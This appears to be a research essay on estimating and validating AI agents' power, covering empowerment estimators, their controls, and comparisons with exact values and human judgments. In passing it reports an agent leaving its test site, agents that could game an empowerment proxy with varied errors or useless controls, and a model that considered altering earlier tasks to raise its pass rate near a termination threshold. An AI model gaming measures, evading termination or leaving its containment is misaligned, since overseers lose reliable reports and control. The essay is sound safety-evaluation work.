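| Four rooms with a movable object; the agent lands in a random room after each action | 12.6 | 2.6 |
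| QR code with a movable object | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Mountain car, with no randomness | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Levy and colleagues attribute the losses in the random environments to inaccurate measurements of how distinct the skills were. The table doesn't show whether those measurements were too high or too low, because an agent would end up with few real skills if it were misled by imaginary ones or if its simulator blurred real ones together.

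One test compares the simulator's predictions with real outcomes. In their 2019 work on pendulum images, Zhao and colleagues did this for three action sequences before computing empowerment. But predictions can look similar to real outcomes and still give the wrong empowerment, which depends on whether different actions lead to different results. A stricter test trains a decoder in the simulator and applies it to real outcomes. In the example with invented error messages, suppose the decoder gives 97% probability to the button it ranks highest and 1% to each of the others. In the simulator, its lower bound is 1.96 bits. On the real site, all three error buttons open the same page, so the decoder gives the correct button only 1% half the time, and the bound falls to −1.34 bits. An evaluator can use a simulator to search for promising states, but should take the final estimate from real outcomes.

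EELMA doesn't simulate the environment, but the same problem would arise if someone trained an agent to raise its EELMA score, which Song and colleagues suggest as future work. The agent could learn whatever behaviour the estimator overrates.

### Real influence that achieves nothing

Some readings are misleading even though the influence they measure is real. On the Reddit tasks in WebArena, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, more than twice the rate of any other model. Its off-site visits included 130 to the real Reddit, 49 to a blank page and 41 to Reddit's help site. The model did badly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3.

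Song and colleagues write in their results that the wandering "artificially inflates" the estimate, but in their discussion of limitations they call it genuine control that is irrelevant to the task. Both explanations may be partly right. An agent that enters an outside address determines which page opens. But live pages also change by themselves, and their text rarely repeats exactly, which can inflate an estimate without any extra control.

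An evaluator could separate these explanations by giving every outside page the same label and estimating again. The new estimate would still include what the agent gains by choosing to leave the site, but not the variety of the outside pages. Whether to exclude the off-site steps entirely depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They are irrelevant for measuring skill at Reddit tasks, but they may be the most important part of the log to an evaluator concerned with containment.

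The retail part of τ-bench is a clearer case of influence without value. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) says that each tool call in the benchmark returns either data or an error, which becomes the agent's next observation. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller Qwen2.5 models' higher scores to their varied invalid calls. Those calls determined which errors came back but didn't help the customer.

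Suppose one agent makes eight kinds of invalid call equally often, and each kind produces its own error. Another agent chooses equally often between two valid calls, each with its own result. The first agent scores 3 bits and the second scores 1 bit. If the evaluator merges all the errors into one state, the first agent's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1 bit.

It is less clear whether the retail results establish a reversed ranking. The models passed between 3% and 7% of 115 tasks, or roughly three to eight tasks each. If each model attempted each task once, these pass rates have standard errors of about two percentage points, so the order of the models by success could be due to chance. Whatever the true order is, the varied errors are good evidence that the estimate measured the wrong thing.

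Merging the error messages and keeping the returned data is better than comparing the store's database before and after each action. The comparison would exclude error messages, but it would also exclude useful lookups, which change only what the agent knows. Training would make the problem with error messages worse, because an agent rewarded for its EELMA score could raise it by making more varied mistakes.

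### Negative estimates

True mutual information is never negative, but the individual terms in its average can be. On the page with two buttons, each button opens the wrong page 10% of the time. If a user presses both equally often, a click that works contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. A click that fails contributes $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.32 bits, because the click lowered the probability of the page that opened from 0.5 to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.53 bits. An evaluator who recorded only two clicks, both failures, would estimate −2.32 bits even with the correct probabilities.

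With enough data, a negative average means that the estimator is wrong. An overconfident decoder or a small-sample correction that subtracts too much can cause this. EELMA subtracts one score from another, and either score may be the cause. Song and colleagues attribute their negative values to a lower bound that happens to fall below zero. However, the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound, so a positive value from the same estimator could be too high.

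Negative values help show how large the errors are. In the login experiment, invalid passwords averaged −0.152 bits over individual entries, so the error for them is at least that large. The error for valid passwords may be different, but their average of 0.210 bits by itself isn't strong evidence of control.

Replacing negative estimates with zero biases their average upward. If the true value is zero everywhere and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the raw estimates average zero, but they average 0.04 bits after the replacement. Evaluators should keep the negative values in the average and report them.

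### Four controls

Each of these controls catches faults that another misses. The table shows which ones expose each fault.

| Fault | Shuffled actions | Setting with no control | Held-out runs | Replay with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise in a count or an entropy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Echo of the action | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden goal | No, but repeated choices do | If goal and recording match | No | Yes |
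| Outcomes invented by a simulator | No | Sometimes | Yes, with real outcomes | Yes |
| Real but useless influence | No | No | No | No |

The evaluator shuffles the recorded actions at random among visits to the same state and runs the whole estimator again. Neuroscientists use the same control when they estimate how much information brain cells carry. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* reports that shuffled data give positive values, which grow as the sample shrinks. A common correction subtracts the average shuffled value from the original estimate.

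According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, this correction gives a slight underestimate when the true information is high. On the logged-in page, with ten presses of each button, the direct estimate is exactly right at 2 bits. Shuffled data give about 0.19 bits, and subtracting this lowers the estimate to about 1.81 bits.

Shuffling can also help show whether there is any effect at all. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* requires the original value to exceed the highest of 100 shuffled values. A state with no effect passes this test about 1% of the time, so an evaluator who tests 200 such states should expect about two false positives.

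For direct estimates, a chi-square test is quicker than shuffling. If there is no true effect and the sample is large, $2N$ times the estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(|A|-1)(|S'|-1)$ degrees of freedom. For 40 clicks on the advert page, the 5% threshold is 0.59 bits. With so few clicks, the chi-square approximation underestimates the bias, so shuffling is more reliable.

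A learned estimator needs retraining for every shuffle, so 100 shuffles with EELMA would take about 400 GPU-hours. Song and colleagues report no shuffled-action test. Few states repeat on websites, so there may be too few actions to shuffle within a state. In that case, the repeated choices described under hidden goals can replace this test.

**2. A setting with no control.** The evaluator runs the complete method in a setting where the right answer is zero. Tsiokos uses a world that keeps changing but offers only one action, and gets 0 bits for horizons of one, two and three steps. This checks the calculation but is too easy a test for a language model agent. A harder version shows the agent pages recorded in someone else's run and ignores everything it does, so any clearly positive estimate is false. If the prompt includes the previous action, this version will reveal the false reading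 that the echo causes. The recording should come from a run with the same goal as the agent's, so that the test also exposes hidden goals.

The test setting should be as complicated as the one the evaluator wants to measure. In a 2020 comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that some variational methods reproduced the known pattern of empowerment in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. Song and colleagues' enclosed grid, where their estimate was very low, comes close to a zero-control test, but they report no equivalent for websites or tools.

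**3. Held-out runs.** To detect memorisation, the evaluator trains the estimator on some runs and computes the result on others. The data has to be split by whole runs, because two steps from the same run often share a goal and much of their text. This test doesn't detect echoes or hidden goals, since they predict the later observation just as well in new runs.

**4. Replay with random actions.** The evaluator saves the full state of the environment and restores it many times, each time taking a random action and then letting the agent continue. No goal or earlier request can influence a random choice, so any remaining link between the action and the later state is an effect of the action. In the corridor example, the reading for the position ten steps later falls from 1 bit to 0.

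To estimate effective empowerment, the evaluator should draw actions with the frequencies the agent itself would use in the recorded state. Drawing them with equal frequencies measures something closer to what the situation permits. Small samples still bias the estimate, by about 0.02 bits with four actions, two possible outcomes and 25 replays of each action.

τ-bench suits this control well, because its databases are ordinary files that an evaluator can restore, and its database tools always respond to a given call in the same way. The simulated customer's replies vary, so each action needs several replays. On a live website, an evaluator generally can't restore the server's data or stop other users from changing it, which is a strong reason to use a test copy.

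Replay doesn't remove echoes, because the observation repeats the action whether it was random or chosen. Replay also can't show whether an effect matters. On the retail tasks, it would confirm that different invalid calls produce different errors, but the evaluator would still have to decide that those differences shouldn't count.

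## Checking a proxy against exact values and human judgments

An estimate can pass all four controls and still measure something other than power. The controls find faults in the estimation. Validation is about whether the number changes when an agent's power changes, and stays the same when it doesn't. An evaluator can check this in four stages:

1. Compare the proxy with exact values in a world small enough to compute them.
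2. Repeat the comparison in larger and larger worlds.
3. Make a change with a known effect in the real environment, such as granting or removing a permission.
4. Compare the proxy with the judgment of people who know the environment.

The early stages have certain answers but artificial worlds. The later ones have realistic worlds, but nobody knows the right answer for sure.

### Exact values in a small world

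On the four example pages, the rank correlation between empowerment and POWER is 0.95. It is below 1 only because the logged-out and coin-toss pages have the same empowerment. The rank correlation between the reachable-state count and POWER is −0.63, mainly because the advert page has the highest count and the lowest POWER.

Four pages are very few, and chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 or more one time in twelve. The result also depends on which pages and goals the evaluator includes:

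| Test set | Empowerment and POWER | Count and POWER |
|---|---|---|
| All four pages, independent uniform rewards | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| The same without the advert page | 0.87 | 0 |
| Any such pages where every button has a certain result | 1 | 1 |
| All four pages, with pages of a kind sharing a reward | 0 | −0.83 |

The third row shows that the count can agree with POWER in one set of worlds but not in another. When chance plays no part, the count ranks these pages in the same order as POWER. An evaluator who tested it only on such pages would think it an ideal substitute, then get a nearly reversed ranking on a site with adverts.

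The last row uses the same pages and changes only the goals. The logged-in page now ties for the lowest POWER, and POWER no longer correlates with empowerment.

### EELMA against direct estimation

Song and colleagues carried out the first stage for EELMA in their two text games. They compared EELMA's value for each state with a direct estimate and reported rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, so EELMA put most states in roughly the right order.

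EELMA was less accurate about the size of the values. The typical error for a single state was about half the average value (0.056 bits against 0.134 in the grid, and 0.158 against 0.295 in the Tower of Hanoi). The means over all states were closer, 11% too high in the grid and 24% too low in the Tower of Hanoi, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. In these games, EELMA is more reliable for an agent's average than for any one state.

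The rank correlations would be more informative with a baseline, because a simple statistic, such as the number of legal moves, might also put the states in nearly the right order. Song and colleagues compare several simple statistics with reward, but not with the direct estimates.

The reference values can also share EELMA's errors, because they come from counts in the same recorded runs that EELMA learned from, not from the rules of the games. If an action preceded some state unusually often by luck, the counts include that pattern and EELMA can learn it too. If the records leave out the agent's goal, both methods credit the action with the goal's influence. The comparison therefore tests whether EELMA can reproduce a calculation from counts, but not whether the runs were representative or whether effective empowerment is a good definition of power.

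An evaluator could calculate an independent reference for the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent has no memory, its move depends on little more than the current arrangement and the goal. There are 81 possibilities for each, which makes 6,561 combinations. The evaluator could estimate the agent's move probabilities by asking it for a move 20 times in each combination, or about 131,000 times in all. Because the rules determine what each move does, matrix algebra then gives the probability of every later state without any recorded runs. Doing the calculation both with and without the goal as part of the state would show how much the goal matters.

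### Asking a language model for a score

Song and colleagues made the same comparison for the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they report were 10 to 25 times too high.

That comparison isn't possible with the 0 to 10 scale in their prompt. The prompt gave 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good scores. Multiplying the direct means by 10 to 25 gives values between 1.3 and 7.4, where one would expect most scores on such a scale to fall.

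The prompt asked for the maximum over policies, so even a correct answer in bits would have looked like an overestimate and failed the test. In the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, the one-move maximum is 1.58 or 2 bits, five to seven times the direct estimate.

A fairer test would compare how the scores and the exact values rank the states, since multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Another option is to fit a conversion from scores to bits on half of the states and test it on the other half. Either way, the model should have to do better than a baseline that uses only the number of different next states, because the prompt supplied that number and the model could have copied it. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also far behind current models, so its failure on even a fair test would be weak evidence about them.

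### Larger worlds

Song and colleagues ran the Tower of Hanoi with three and five disks as well as four. They compared those results with a theoretical maximum rather than direct estimates, so it is unclear whether EELMA's error grows with the size of the puzzle.

Some errors can't appear in a small world. The four-disk puzzle has 81 arrangements, so nothing can carry more than 6.3 bits of information about a later arrangement. EELMA's batches of 256 cap its estimate of each of the two quantities it subtracts at 8 bits, and the true values can't exceed that cap until the puzzle has six disks (729 arrangements, or up to 9.5 bits). A good result with four disks is therefore no evidence that the method works when the true values exceed the cap.

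The Tower of Hanoi suits the second stage well because each extra disk triples the number of arrangements. Twelve disks have 531,441 arrangements, still few enough for value iteration. Running a language model through all of them would take a lot of compute, but an evaluator can test the estimator on a scripted agent instead. If the script makes the best move 80% of the time and a random move otherwise, the evaluator knows its action probabilities exactly and can compute the value the estimator should return.

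The exact measures can also agree less with each other as worlds get larger. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured agreement in their random one-step environments with Kendall's τ, which we can convert into the share of state pairs that two measures rank in the same order. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on 93% of pairs with three outcomes and four actions, but on 85% with eight outcomes and 12 actions. For goal revelation and its floor, the share fell from 85% to 78%. Agreement was higher where each action usually had one likely result. All these worlds are tiny compared with a website, so the decline is a reason to expect less agreement there, but we can't use it to calculate how much less.

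### Training an agent to raise the proxy

A rank correlation summarises all states, but an agent that maximises a proxy seeks out the few states with the highest scores. Suppose a proxy puts 1,000 states in exactly the right order but ranks one further state first when it should be last. The rank correlation is still 0.994, yet an agent trained to raise the proxy will head for that state, where it has the least power.

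Training can also produce situations that no test included. An agent allowed to redesign the logged-out page can add sixteen buttons that each set a different background colour. Empowerment then rises from 1 bit to 4.2 bits, more than twice the value for the logged-in page, but a user who doesn't care about colours gains nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the advantage of such useless controls over useful ones can grow without limit. They recommend using their log-based bound on goal revelation only for monitoring, because a measurement becomes unreliable when the system being measured is rewarded on it.

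A proxy can match the exact values of the user's empowerment and still miss harm to someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines assistants that raise one person's empowerment while a bystander is present. Some actions help the user but hurt the bystander, and an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment has no reason to avoid them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments.

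Anyone who trains an agent on a proxy should repeat the comparison with exact values after training, using the states the trained agent visits. If agreement is lower than in the first comparison, the agent has probably found states that the proxy overestimates.

### Changes with a known effect

Exact values aren't available for a real website, but an evaluator can often work out how a particular change should affect them. The table lists five changes to the logged-in page. The last column is for an agent that keeps pressing the original four buttons equally often.

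| Change | Count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| A new permission adds four buttons, each with its own new page | 8 | 3 | 0.89 | 2 |
| A lost permission makes two buttons open the same refusal page | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| New wording on every page | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
| A fifth button opens one of the existing pages | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |
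| Each end page shows one of eight random adverts | 32 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |

The POWER value in the last row assumes that no goal concerns the adverts. The last three changes are as important as the first two, because if an estimator responds to new wording as well as to a new permission, we can't conclude that it detects permissions.

Effective empowerment stays at 2 bits after the new permission because the agent hasn't discovered the new buttons. An unchanged EELMA score alone doesn't show whether the estimator or the agent missed the change. An evaluator can find out by telling the agent about the new buttons or by choosing its actions at random.

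The evaluator should also assign the permission at random. In the login experiment, agents got access by reading and typing the password correctly, so the runs with access were also the runs in which the agent had done this successfully. If the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which runs start with access, then apart from chance differences, the two groups will differ only in the permission. This is easy in τ-bench, where agents act through a fixed list of functions and the evaluator can remove one. The change should be large enough to detect, because retraining EELMA with another random seed can shift a WebArena estimate by 0.1 bits.

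### Correlation with reward is evidence of skill

Song and colleagues' main evidence that their measure is useful is its correlation with task reward. This is a reasonable test of whether effective empowerment reflects skill, but not of whether it reflects power, which is different from skill.

*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective from subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment is the control an agent could have in principle, computed from how the environment really behaves. Subjective empowerment is the control the agent believes it has, computed from its own beliefs about the environment. True empowerment is what the agent can in fact do. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell by more than 90%. Objective empowerment hadn't changed, since the grid still permitted the same things, but the agent had become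 worse at using it.

Ranking agents by reward can give the opposite order from ranking them by the power their access gives them. Suppose a strong model has a read-only account and completes 60% of the tasks that such an account allows, while a weak model has administrator's rights and completes 10%. The strong model ranks first on reward, but only the weak model can delete the database, which it might do by accident. Testing a measure of power would take at least four groups, one for each combination of model and account. A measure of what the agent's situation permits should change with the account and not with the model, while a measure of skill should do the reverse.

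*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) also reports an unstable link with reward in game-playing agents, with correlations between empowerment and task reward ranging from 0.00 to 0.61 across its tables. Empowerment correlates better with how closely an agent's behaviour resembles human play, at 0.44 to 0.93. However, the entropy of what the agent sees correlates more strongly with human similarity in every table, at 0.83 to 0.96. Entropy can't distinguish control from chance, so a high correlation with human similarity doesn't show that a measure captures control either.

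### What people choose

The largest body of human evidence is about choices. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, the game that Pan and colleagues later gave to language models. Both studies measure an element's empowerment by counting the new elements it leads to. Players saw the names and pictures of their elements, but not the empowerment values.

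Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player tried with a random one that the same player could have tried. Both empowerment (regression coefficient 0.38) and a preference for little-used elements (0.22) helped predict the choice. Players were also more likely to keep playing after finding elements that lead to many others.

Part of the empowerment effect comes from players guessing which combinations will work, since a failed combination leads to nothing. When Brändle and colleagues matched each choice with an alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure, an effect remained, with a coefficient of 0.08. They used a different version of the empowerment values for this analysis, so the coefficient isn't strictly comparable with the one obtained without matching.

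Their most useful result for validation comes from two smaller versions of a similar game. In one, 97 people saw ordinary names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played with the same underlying combinations but saw meaningless words for names and scrambled pictures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second. The elements offered the same number of options in both versions, so people were responding to the options they could infer, which is closer to subjective than to objective empowerment. A person judging an unfamiliar administration panel with cryptic labels may also struggle to infer which options it offers.

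The game also leaves out chance, because a given combination always has the same result. It therefore can't show whether people's judgments of the advert page would have the same error as the count.

Two other findings are more closely related to how people fare when they have control, but neither comes from asking people to judge power. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) studied adults and children in the survival game Crafter and found that those with higher exploration scores also had higher empowerment. Their entropy was higher too, so the result doesn't favour either measure. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they were highly empowered. Frustration is a kind of judgment, but people can also be frustrated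 by a task just because it is hard.

### What annotators label

Human judgments of language model agents mostly concern whether an agent seeks power, not how much it has. An early example, the 2023 text adventure benchmark MACHIAVELLI, used a language model to label power-seeking and other harmful conduct in its games' scenes. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) follows the MACHIAVELLI paper in defining power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs.

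Azarm and colleagues had seven models carry out 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux system. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged every task and flagged 51 for power-seeking. Two graduate researchers in AI safety then reviewed all 51, along with 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed. They saw the full record, including the instructions, every command, the agent's stated reasoning and any alerts sent to it. They upheld 40 of the flags, rejected 11, and found no power-seeking in the 51 randomly chosen tasks.

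The two annotators labelled the tasks independently, but Azarm and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other or whether they knew the judge's verdicts, which could have influenced their labels. Without those facts, the annotators' agreement with the judge is hard to interpret.

The absence of missed cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Azarm and colleagues found no misses in a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks and generalized this to all 2,749. But with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence, or about 157 missed cases, compared with 40 confirmed ones. The annotators then checked more unflagged tasks and found no misses, which lowers that limit, but Azarm and colleagues don't say how many.

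We shouldn't expect these labels to match a formal measure of power. An agent that has full control of the system but does only its assigned work is labeled benign, even though its empowerment may be very large. Conversely, the judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 a self-preservation score of 0.5 for considering whether to repair earlier tasks to raise its pass rate, which was just below a termination threshold. The agent didn't act on the idea, so there was no effect for a measure of influence to detect.

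Stated reasoning helps annotators tell intention from error. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes invented another task and started it without being asked, and Azarm and colleagues attributed some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination. But annotators who rely on the record can miss a motive that the agent doesn't state. They also see only the options it used, since a permission it acquired but never used may appear in at most one line of a long log.

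### When judgment and formula disagree

One view is that human judgment should override the formula, because we accept a definition of power only if it fits clear cases. Turner and colleagues argue this way against empowerment. In a case like theirs, a user makes two clicks on each of two sites. On the first site, the user chooses between two middle pages and then, separately, between two final pages. On the second, the first click determines both the middle page and the final page. Empowerment is 1 bit on both sites, whether measured over one click or two, yet the first site clearly gives the user more control. POWER matches that judgment. With independent uniform rewards, final pages the user cannot leave, and $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 0.667 on the first site and 0.617 on the second.

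In such a case, we can use the judgment to improve the formula instead of abandoning it. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity between actions and whole trajectories, which gives 2 bits and 1 bit here. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of this kind.

Song and colleagues also concede that their measure doesn't capture the intuition that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They note that empowerment leaves out influence over what other people believe and decide. Most people would recognise that an agent has power if it can talk an administrator into changing a setting, but an evaluator who records only web pages may never measure that power.

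The opposite view is that human judgment should give way, because people often lack the facts and their intuitions can conflict. The players with scrambled pictures couldn't see options that were there. Even when people have all the facts, their intuitions can be inconsistent. Pattanaik and Xu proved that three axioms, each of which looks reasonable, together imply ranking sets of options by size, which few people accept. We therefore have to give up at least one of these intuitions.

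When the formula and human judgments disagree, which one to revise depends on the reason. If people change their minds when they see what each action does and how often, the formula was right about something they had missed. If informed people still reject the result and agree with one another, the evaluator should change the measure or the description of states, or stop calling the result power. The arithmetic can still be right in that case, as it is for the switchboard, whose 9 bits correctly measure influence that nobody wants.

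### A direct comparison

No published study appears to compare a formal measure with people's ratings of power in a language environment. An evaluator could run such a study on a test copy of an online shop.

The evaluator would use 400 pairs of saved situations. In 100 of them, one situation offers everything the other does and more, so there is a right answer, and a rater who often misses it has misunderstood the task. The count, empowerment and POWER rank the other 300 pairs differently, for example because of random adverts, duplicate buttons, useless settings or a permission that doesn't show on the page. The evaluator would compute all three measures by restoring each situation and trying the actions many times, and would use a published list of goals for POWER.

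At least three people who run such sites would judge each pair. They would first see only what the agent sees and say in which situation it could do more. Then they would get a list of each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and answer again. The difference between the two answers shows how much of the disagreement came from missing facts. Raters should also say separately in which situation the agent could better achieve the listed goals, because they may reasonably answer differently about influence and usefulness.

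The evaluator should report how often the raters agreed with one another, since a measure can hardly match their verdicts if they don't share any. The evaluator should also keep half of the pairs sealed until the measures and the description of states are final, so that no one can adjust them to fit the raters' verdicts. The 150 sealed pairs on which the measures differ would be enough to estimate each measure's rate of agreement with the majority verdict to within about 8 percentage points, at 95% confidence.
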